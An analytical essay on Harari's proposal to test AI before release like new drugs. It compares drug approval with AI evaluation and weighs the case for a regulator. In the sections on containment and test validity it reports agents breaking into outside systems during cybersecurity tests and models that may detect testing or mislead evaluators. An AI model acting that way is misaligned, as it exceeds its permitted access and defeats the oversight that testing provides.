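# Yuval Noah Harari's call to safety-test AI before release like new drugs

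## What Harari said in 2023, and what he has said since

In March and April 2023 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that companies should not release powerful AI tools to the public until they have made the tools safe, just as drug companies may not sell new medicines before testing them. He made the comparison in an essay with two co-authors, an essay of his own and a talk, and drew a different conclusion from it each time.

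Harari works at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and wrote *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. His books have sold more than 50 million copies, according to *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview in the Spanish newspaper El País (Jiménez Barca, 2026). His co-authors, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that aims to make technology serve human interests better. All three were reacting to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released on 14 March 2023. It was far more capable than the first ChatGPT, and Microsoft and Google were racing to put similar tools into their own products.

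Premarket approval means that a company may not sell a product until a regulator has assessed the company's evidence and approved the product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this rule to new medicines, and the burden of proof falls on the maker.

### Three versions of the comparison

The earliest version of the call comes from Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay in the New York Times of 24 March. They offered two precedents. Drug companies must put new medicines through rigorous safety checks before selling them, and biotech labs may not release new viruses to impress their shareholders. Their conclusion is milder than either precedent. They argued that AI systems as powerful as GPT-4 should not become entangled with billions of lives "at a pace faster than cultures can safely absorb them".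 This would limit the speed of deployment, whereas a drug that fails its trials does not reach patients at all. They also named no test, pass mark or body to judge the results. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, Fortune's report on the essay that same day, noted that it offered no specific ideas on regulation or legislation. The three authors wanted world leaders to provide time for institutions dating from the 19th century to catch up.

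Five weeks later, on 28 April, the Economist published Harari's essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which used the comparison with drugs to make a concrete proposal. He wrote that a pharmaceutical company has to test a drug's short-term and long-term side effects before release, so technology companies should not release new AI tools "before they are made safe". He then asked for "an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for new technology", and he wanted it "yesterday". The essay drops the earlier comparison with viruses and adds an agency and a concern with long-term effects. It is the only one of the three texts in which Harari asked for something like premarket approval, and he gave the idea only a few sentences. He did not explain what the agency would test, or what it would do about models already available to the public. "Made safe" is also a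 stricter standard than medicines meet, since many approved drugs have serious side effects.

In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk he gave in April at the Frontiers Forum, a science conference, Harari (2023) repeated the drug and virus sentences from the Times almost word for word. This time, though, he concluded that governments must "immediately ban" the release of any more revolutionary AI tools until they are safe. He did not propose an agency or say who would decide when a tool had become safe enough. He said explicitly that AI research could go on, just as scientists can study viruses without releasing them.

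A member of that audience objected that plenty of people can train an AI in a basement, while nobody can easily build a nuclear reactor there. Harari replied that powerful AI systems still took so much computing power and money that only a few corporations and governments could make them. He added that people need time to work out which regulations they want. The ban was therefore partly meant to buy time, which makes his position closer to the Times essay than the talk's stronger wording suggests.

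Harari called for an FDA equivalent in the Economist essay, not in the Times one. He wrote the Times essay, including its sentence about drug companies, with Harris and Raskin, although Fortune's headline credited the essay to him alone.

### The side effects he feared

The danger Harari described in the talk came from AI's command of language and had little to do with robots or conscious machines. He said there was no evidence that the new tools had feelings, but that they could threaten civilisation without them. Laws, gods, nations and money exist, he argued, because people tell and believe stories about them, and more than 90% of money is only information on computers. A machine that handles language better than the average person can therefore influence all of these institutions through the stories that sustain them.

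In the Economist essay, Harari asked readers to picture the 2024 American presidential race with AI tools that could mass-produce fake news stories and scriptures for new cults. He also imagined people arguing online about abortion or climate change with bots they mistook for humans. Those people would be wasting their effort, because a bot has no opinions to change, but it can keep refining its messages until one works. People might also come to rely on a single AI adviser for everything they now get from search engines and newspapers, which would give great influence to whoever controls it.

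His most distinctive worry was "fake intimacy", meaning a user's emotional attachment to a machine that feels nothing in return. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but he was struck that a man would risk a lucrative career for a chatbot. He wondered what else people might do for one, such as vote for a particular politician.

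All three texts argue that democracy is a conversation and depends on language, so if machines corrupt the language, citizens can no longer govern themselves by talking. The Times essay offers social media as a precedent. The AI in a news feed only chooses which posts people see, but the essay claims that even this was enough to polarise societies and damage mental health. It gives little argument for this claim, and polarisation has other possible explanations.

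The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) raised a sharper doubt in a Twitter thread the day after the Times essay. He argued that being fluent is different from being able to manipulate people. A politician in front of a crowd can see how his words affect people and adjust what he says, but GPT-4 could not measure how its conversations affected anyone's behaviour afterwards. This was a fair objection about GPT-4 but not about AI in general, and Giansiracusa accepted that the danger might become real later.

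AI researchers take these kinds of harm seriously. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, the highest share for any scenario. The manipulation of large-scale public opinion came second at 79%. The fear about democracy also has some expert support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put a roughly 25% chance on two of eight large democracies sliding into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Panellists who expected more such cases pointed to better tools for states to surveil, censor and repress their citizens. Harari's bots and companions play no obvious part in this.

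If Harari was right about the harm, it is an unusual side effect, because it might show up in an electorate but not in any single user. Users may even be content with the product.

Harari's other proposal, requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI, fits the harm more closely. In both the Economist essay and the talk, he said this was the first regulation he would suggest. The rule would apply during each conversation, so it would need no laboratory test or approval before release. Answering questions after the talk, Harari added that democracies could adopt it on their own even if authoritarian governments refused. He also saw no free-speech problem, since freedom of expression is a human right and bots are not human. The rule would address the problem of people unknowingly arguing with bots online. It would do much less about fake intimacy, which can develop even when someone knows they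 are talking to a chatbot, as Lemoine did with LaMDA.

### The aeroplane and the survey

The authors open the Times essay by asking readers whether they would still board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it told them there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone. They then cite a 2022 survey of over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They write that half of those surveyed saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI.

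The essay loosely summarizes a real survey. The research group AI Impacts reports in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that it contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts did not select people for any connection with the leading companies.

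Nor did all 738 answer the question behind the headline figure. AI Impacts gave different questions to different random groups, and two of the questions dealt directly with extinction:

- 149 people gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%.
- 162 people gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10%.

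The essay's wording about disempowerment matches both questions, but its claim that half gave 10% or more fits only the answers to the question about control. "Half of those surveyed" therefore seems to mean half of 162 people. Fewer than half gave an answer that high to the more general question. As AI Impacts pointed out, this difference is odd. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The group suggested that the gap was either noise or a well-known bias that makes a more detailed story seem more probable.

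The figure is not a fabrication, and a random group of 162 is a fair, if noisy, sample of the respondents. On a separate question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. However, a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, which readers of the essay would not have guessed.

I think the aeroplane comparison is the bigger problem. Giansiracusa called it "wildly misleading". Engineers who estimate the risk of a crash have well-understood physics and a great deal of data, while the AI estimates were in his view "just made-up numbers". He also suspected bias, because AI experts benefit when their technology looks immensely powerful, whereas an airline gains nothing by telling passengers that flying is dangerous. One could add that the passenger wants to know the risk of a particular flight,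 while the survey question covered future systems and had no time limit.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered criticisms of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. She did not claim that the forecasts were reliable. She defended collecting them because people had often said nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers show this to be untrue. She also found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so alarmed volunteers are probably not driving the result. This is a good answer to the worry about who took part, but it does not address Giansiracusa's point about incentives, which would apply to the whole profession. The survey supports the claim that many researchers do not rule out catastrophe, but does not justify comparing their forecasts with an engineer's failure rate.

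Giansiracusa had no such complaint about the drug sentence. He quoted it in full and wrote "Amen to this!!", then objected to the next line, which calls AI "humanity's most consequential technology". He closed by calling the essay's conclusions about what to do "spot on". His thread illustrates that the case for testing AI before release does not depend on the 10% figure, just as people can want a new drug tested without believing it might end the species.

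Later results have barely changed. The 2023 survey went to some 20,000 researchers from six publication venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. The median was again 5% on the general extinction question, which 1,321 people answered, and 10% on the question about control, which 661 answered. A new version that asked about the next hundred years also had a median of 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome on that scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* openly acknowledges that such numbers are uncertain, and mentions a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace replied.

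### From release to superintelligence

Harari also signed texts written by other people, which ask for different things. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. The Wire's *Tech Experts and Insiders Call For Pause on Development of AI Tools* named Harari as a signatory, and TechPlugged's *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause* listed Harris and Raskin too. In terms of the drug comparison, the letter would halt some laboratory research before there was any product to release, whereas the proposal in Harari's talk a few weeks later would have halted only sales. The two policies are compatible, since the letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development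 in general.

That September he gave a historical reason for not learning by trial and error. Fortune (2023) quoted him saying that with earlier technology it took "a century, a century and a half" of failed experiments to get things right. He added that "maybe we don't survive it this time", and that even if we do, the failures could destroy hundreds of millions of lives.

The most developed version of the idea published under Harari's name is a paper with 24 co-authors, which appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as evidence that societies need government oversight of risky technology and can make it work. It puts the burden of proof on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers would have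 to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Governments would set those limits and have experts check the argument. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development itself. The paper covers much of what the Economist essay left out, but with so many authors, one cannot tell how much of it is Harari's own.

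By 2025 his attention had moved to superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. On 22 October of that year, the Future of Life Institute released a statement, which Harari also signed, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, which its website now dates to March 2026, quotes him as calling superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and recommending controllable AI tools instead. As with medicines, the default is prohibition until someone shows good reason for approval. But this prohibition applies to development itself, and no drug regulator makes approval depend on public support.

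He made the same distinction in London on 5 October 2026, in a conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) includes the exchange. Ressa asked whether AI development should be stopped or paused, and he answered that he was "obviously" not advocating that, since the technology has real benefits to offer doctors, schools and transport. But he called the race to superintelligence "ideological, almost religious", and "unsafe". The 2023 letter, which he signed, already distinguished useful tools from a reckless race, but it put the boundary just above GPT-4, and he has since moved it.

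In the same conversation he complained that people usually compare AI with earlier technologies to play down the danger. He said AI is unlike the printing press or the atom bomb because it is an agent, not a tool, and makes decisions by itself. He had told Jiménez Barca much the same in July, saying that a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or commit murder. If Harari is right, this somewhat weakens his own 2023 comparison with drugs, because a medicine cannot make decisions either, while an AI might behave differently when it is being tested.

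## Whether AI can be tested the way drugs are

Harari's argument assumes that drug companies test for short-term and long-term side effects before release, which is only partly right. American law also requires proof that a medicine works, and many long-term effects are discovered only after it goes on sale. AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, can copy some parts of this system well but others hardly at all.

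### How a drug reaches the American market

A developer starts in the laboratory and with animals. Before giving the drug to people it must file an application containing the animal and toxicity results, manufacturing details and a plan for each study. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the agency then has 30 days to review the application. It can order a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, though it rarely does. Trials on people usually run in three phases:

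- **Phase 1** involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers learn how much of the drug the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. About 70% of drugs move on.
- **Phase 2** involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. It yields more safety data but is too small to show whether the drug helps. About 33% move on.
- **Phase 3** involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It tests for a benefit and supplies most of the safety data. Between 25% and 30% move on.

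Multiplying the three rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3.

The company then applies to sell the drug and must submit all its data, from animal studies to phase 3 trials. The review team has 6 to 10 months to decide, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The agency judges whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use and settles the wording of the label with the company. Reviewers also check that the factory can keep the drug's identity, strength and purity constant, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains. Approval therefore covers a specific substance, manufacturing process and use.

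Drugs undergo post-market surveillance because, in the words of the FDA's *Step 5*, "it is impossible to have complete information" about a drug's safety when it is approved. The FDA collects reports of problems from companies, health professionals and patients, and can add warnings or take stronger action. The US National Academies also say that substantial uncertainty remains until a large and diverse population has used a drug over time. Safety problems rarely lead to withdrawal. The Alliance for Patient Access, an advocacy group, cites a study of problems found after approval that counted three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications.

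So Harari was right that companies must look for side effects first, but wrong if he meant that they find the long-term ones. He also didn't mention benefits. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models before release, recounts how an American company sold a liquid strep medicine in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety, but it didn't require evidence of effectiveness until 1962. A rule requiring only that AI tools be safe resembles the 1938 law more than today's.

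The omission matters because regulators accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that prolongs life. An agency told only to make sure that AI is safe would have no benefit to weigh against the risks.

### Setting AI evaluation beside drug approval

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell discussed the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Their central doubt, quoted in *Certified Safe*, is that approval works in "the world of large samples and well-defined risks", to which AI does not belong. But they also thought AI companies, like drug companies, would have good reason to behave well in front of the regulator. Drug companies depend on a stream of future approvals, and AI companies would too, because each model is out of date within a year or so.

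*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, though its scheme is modeled mainly on how the United States certifies new types of aircraft and only secondarily on how it approves drugs. A developer planning to train a very large model would first predict what the model will be able to do at successive points in training, and would need a permit to begin. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. The developer would then run the tests, the regulator would repeat a sample of them, and approval would come with conditions. The table lists the stages for a drug beside their nearest AI counterparts, most of which come from this scheme.

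| Stage for a drug | Nearest stage for an AI model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Tests on partly trained versions of the model | Partly: new abilities can appear abruptly later in training |
| Permission to test on people | Permission to train | Well in principle, if the regulator can tell in advance which models are dangerous |
| Phases 1 and 2 | Attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour | Well for finding faults, but there is no safe dose to establish |
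| Phase 3, with a control group | Benchmarks, and trials comparing people with and without the model | Only for harms that researchers can define and observe in individuals |
| Application | A written safety argument with supporting evidence | The document carries over, but nobody has a complete list of requirements |
| Approval for a stated use | Approval for stated conditions of access | Weakly, since one model serves countless purposes |
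| Post-market surveillance | Incident reports, repeat tests, withdrawal | Well for models that run on the company's computers, badly for open-weight models |

In some ways, AI is easier to test and withdraw than a drug. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover a poisonous medicine, whereas a company that hosts its own model can switch it off. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run them, and no company can recall the copies. Tests on software are also quick to repeat, and every copy of a model is identical.

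However, AI testing lacks four things that drug testing relies on. One is a fixed product. A drug company needs FDA approval to change a medicine's formulation or strength, but AI companies routinely retrain released models to correct faults. Outsiders can also make a model more capable without altering it, by building software around it or finding better ways to prompt it. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator repeat a sample of the tests after significant changes, while the model stays in use.

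An AI model also has no single intended use. The proposed approval would specify who may access the model and through what channel, but not for what purpose. The difference from drugs is one of degree, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved to treat. But a doctor still has to decide to prescribe it, and the FDA bars companies from advertising unapproved uses.

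Experts also do not agree on how to measure harm. A drug trial can count deaths and heart attacks. *Certified Safe* gives the example of American rules for commercial rocket launches, which cap expected casualties from certain hazards at 0.0001. There is no reliable way to calculate such a figure for most AI risks. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators may assume no future harm will be much worse than those already seen, which would be a serious mistake with a technology only a few years old. *Certified Safe* identifies two "deep" problems that need much more work: listing every requirement a safe model must meet, and showing that a model meets each one.

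Two years later the situation had not improved much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at the independent evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, observed that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra explained that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Publicly agreed criteria are scarce even where the US government assesses models. Its voluntary review uses classified criteria and covers only cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

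Finally, AI has no known dose. Phase 1 drug trials are run largely to find one, and the label lists it for patients. For a chatbot, the dose might be hours of conversation, the computing power spent on each answer or the number of copies working together. And if someone uses a model to plan an attack, the people harmed may never have used it.

### Rare harms and shared harms

Suppose a company tests a product on 3,000 people, the top of the phase 3 range, and none is harmed. If each person's risk of harm is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is the 95% upper limit on the risk. Any higher risk would probably have harmed at least one person.

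With this result, there could still be up to 100 cases among 100,000 patients taking a drug, or up to a million among a billion users of an AI model. The real number might be zero, but the trial cannot establish that. To bring the upper limit for a billion users down to 1,000 cases, the company would have to test three million people and find no harm in any of them.

No drug company could run a trial of that size before approval. An AI company could get closer by releasing a model to a few million users and watching them before a wider release, but those users would then be the test subjects. The calculation also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't affect another's. That assumption is often false for AI, because a user who finds a way around a model's safeguards can post the method for thousands of others to copy.

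A much larger trial would still miss the harm Harari feared most, which was damage to the public conversation on which democracies depend. A Phase 3 trial gives a drug to some patients but not to a control group, and treats the difference in their outcomes as the drug's effect. If a trial gave a chatbot to half of three million volunteers, the control group would still read the same websites, argue with the same bots and vote in the same elections as the other half. If AI-written posts then cut the share of people who trust the news from 50% to 40% across the whole country, trust would fall to 40% in both groups and the trial would show no effect.

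Medicine has a similar problem with antibiotics. Heavy use breeds resistant bacteria, which also infect people who never took the drug, and a trial comparing individual patients is a poor way to measure that. Researchers sometimes randomise whole communities instead. AI companies could similarly release a product in some countries before others. But online posts cross borders, countries differ in many other ways, and national elections come only every few years, so only a very large effect would stand out.

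A trial could test some of Harari's fears. Emotional attachment to a chatbot and changes of mind after talking to one both occur in individuals, so a trial with a control group could measure either if it lasted long enough. It could also help settle Giansiracusa's doubt about whether a fluent model can manipulate people.

### Whether withholding release makes research safe

Harari's proposed ban exempted research, by analogy with the study of viruses. The drug comparison suggests a stricter rule, because drug developers need permission before the first human trial, usually years before they have anything to sell. The virus comparison depends on the laboratory being able to contain what it studies.

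Containment during testing has already failed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented any of these incidents.

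Companies also use models internally before they sell them, if they sell them at all. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only in-house. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, covers unreleased models and considers catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. For the main forms of misalignment examined, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm through outside use unlikely compared with harm through its own use. This comparison excludes deliberate misuse by customers, but it still places a substantial part of the danger in internal use, which Harari's proposed ban would not cover.

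A trained model can also be stolen, since it amounts to a computer file and whoever copies the file has the model. *Certified Safe* cites research by the think tank RAND suggesting that even heavy spending on security might not keep out a determined state. This is one reason its scheme starts before training. The paper also rates secret use inside a company as one of the hardest violations for a regulator to detect, and recommends protecting whistleblowers.

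Harari's claim holds up better for the harms that worried him. Bots cannot flood an election, and AI companions cannot win people's affection, until somebody gives them access to the public, so withholding release would prevent both unless the AI were stolen or escaped.

### What a passed test is worth

Unlike a medicine, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. *Certified Safe* compares the problem to the case of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. People at Volkswagen arranged that deception, and an employee eventually confessed, whereas an AI model might deceive its developer as well as the regulator. In some experiments, chatbots have misled their evaluators.

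The clearest recent evidence on what assessments can establish comes from an outside review of that same *Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's argument for METR that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

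Current assessments can therefore give some assurance that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, but much less that a more capable model would refrain from causing one. Even the first assurance may not hold for the next model, which may have abilities that the last one lacked. Relying on it is like declaring a drug safe because the dose is small, when the manufacturer plans to keep raising it.

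The review was more limited than an FDA inspection. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it requested only minor changes and removed nothing. Better access does not necessarily remove uncertainty. METR had extensive unpublished data when it assessed the section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a drug trial, the company normally defines success before the trial begins to avoid this sort of uncertainty.

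Testing is still useful. A basic toxicity test would have exposed the 1937 medicine without a trial of thousands, and AI tests can catch dangers too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company puts "very strong biological safeguards" on its models because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials".

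An uplift trial compares how well people perform a task with and without a model's help, in this case a task relevant to making biological weapons. It is probably the closest thing AI has to a phase 3 trial, because it has a control group and a danger defined beforehand. The results led to restrictions on what the released models would help with, but did not keep them off the market. A drug's label limits its use in a similar way, although software can enforce some of the limits itself. Amodei was defending his company's record and had an interest in stressing how much the safeguards cost it. But he also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, which suggests that the trials had identified a real danger.

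## Whether a government agency should decide on release

A company can test its own model and decide whether to release it. An agency like the FDA could refuse release unless the maker proved the model safe. Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with AI. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, was inconclusive, so Anthropic's models would fail if the company had to prove them safe but pass if the government had to prove them dangerous.

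Even supporters of approval don't think a government could open such an agency right away. *Certified Safe* calls for "earnest consideration" of the idea, but lists seven preparatory steps, three of them urgent.

### The cost of delay

Critics of the FDA argue that its staff have an incentive to delay approvals, because approving a harmful drug can lead to news stories about the victims and congressional hearings, while patients who die without a useful drug may never learn that it existed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critical account of the agency, quotes Henry Miller, who led its review of a new form of insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if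 anything went wrong.

Delays in that era could be deadly. European doctors could prescribe beta blockers to heart patients from 1967, but American doctors had to wait until 1976 because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours. Critics estimated that the drugs would save at least 10,000 lives a year, as Henninger recounts in *Drug Lag*. He also cites a study of 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986, which found that 72% had already been on sale abroad, for an average of 5.5 years.

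Henninger wrote newspaper editorials on drug regulation and was not neutral, but later research supports the view that the old system was too slow. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its deliberately high estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was about 56,000 years.

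The FDA has since become much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) reports that its median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after 2012. *Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances* (Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues, 2025) covers medicines that the American and European regulators approved between 2018 and 2023. Where both approved a medicine, the FDA was more than six months ahead in 57% of cases and more than six months behind in 11%. The incentive to delay still exists, but money and deadlines can counteract much of it.

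Faster approval has drawbacks when it relies on weaker evidence. The FDA can approve a cancer drug early based on scans or laboratory results and ask for proof of longer survival later. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. But more than half of the patients received drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit, and three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain. Most of the harm from delay would therefore have come from a few drugs.

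A ten-month review would be far worse for an AI company than for a drug company, because models go out of date so quickly. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) warns that federal reviews can't keep up with development cycles measured in months, and notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. An AI review need not take so long. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of up to thirty days, about a tenth of the FDA's median, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Customers waiting for a new model can also usually keep using the old one, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment.

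In remarks reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University says that barriers to release would lengthen the period when companies have advanced models that the public and independent experts cannot examine. Drugs don't have this problem. An agency could partly solve it for AI by giving outside experts access during its review.

The critics' argument also assumes that regulators can correct a mistaken approval. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and a fresh review, while nobody complains about a good drug they have never heard of. That assumption holds for an AI model that its maker can switch off, but not for an open-weight model or for a harm too large to recover from.

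### Thalidomide and trust

The classic example in favor of requiring government approval is thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began selling in the late 1950s and advertised as completely safe. Doctors prescribed it for morning sickness. It was sold in 46 countries, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). The United States did not approve it at the time. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician responsible, resisted pressure to approve it because she had read reports of nerve damage in patients and worried about the effects in pregnancy.

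Kelsey could learn from people in other countries who were already taking the drug. An AI regulator might not have that advantage, because AI companies often release a model in many countries at once. Her success also doesn't show that reviews have to be long. She worked under the 1938 safety law, which, as Henninger points out, let a company sell a drug if the FDA did not object within sixty days.

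Approval may also help the companies it restrains. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Grimmer and Lomazoff, makes this argument with a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator demands higher quality than the firm does and can refuse a product. Suppose a product has succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, so that its expected quality is 0.30, and the regulator demands 0.32. The firm must run another trial. If it succeeds, expected quality rises to 4/11, or about 0.36, and the regulator approves the product. Without the regulator, the firm would have saved the cost of the trial and sold the product at an expected quality of 0.30.

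Buyers therefore know more about the approved products. In the model, they buy more and switch more readily to better ones, even if approval barely improves the quality of what is on sale. Carpenter and his co-authors say this is not a complete case for creating new FDAs, because they left out some of the costs. They also assume that experiments are unbiased and that nobody can anticipate the results. AI evaluations don't meet those conditions if an AI system can recognise that it is being tested. It is also unclear whether AI companies need approval to attract buyers, since they have found a mass market without it. Approval might do more to reassure cautious buyers, such as hospitals.

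### Political abuse

In May 2023 the economist Pierre Lemieux replied to Harari's Economist essay on the website Econlib. He shared some of Harari's fear, and saw a race between creating something like intelligence and educating people well enough that they could not be dominated by robots or "the tyrants who would use them". But he called it a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to protect people from the robots, when it might end up "unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals". He thought the risk would be much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments were free to share AI.

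Lemieux treats approving AI as if it were the same as controlling it. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but that power does not let it give the drug to anyone. A government that wants AI for surveillance can buy or build it whether or not an approval agency exists.

It is more plausible that a government would use approval as leverage. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. He thinks the risk is especially high because people use AI to create expressive content. The James Madison Institute, another think tank opposed to such vetting, argues that if a company cannot earn revenue from a model until it is approved, an administration can demand concessions, including limits on the model's output. Castro adds that AI models resemble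 publishing more than medicine, and American law has long rejected government approval before publication.

Harari's proposal is particularly vulnerable to this objection because the harms he feared come from what AI tells people. An agency that tested for them would have to judge political persuasion, while a regulator checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons can mostly ignore its politics. Harari answers that bots have no right to free expression, but the people and companies using them do.

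The usual safeguards against abuse are legal standards, independence and court review. Londoño makes a good case for legal standards, though he opposes FDA-style approval. He says a process established by Congress would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. He found none of this in the White House's informal approach, under which an export-control order had kept Anthropic's newest models off the market for weeks. A government can evidently pressure AI companies without an approval agency, and with fewer rules to restrain it.

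Making an agency independent now protects it less from the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies at will, overturning a 1935 precedent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Presidents could already dismiss the head of the FDA, so the FDA model never depended on protection from dismissal.

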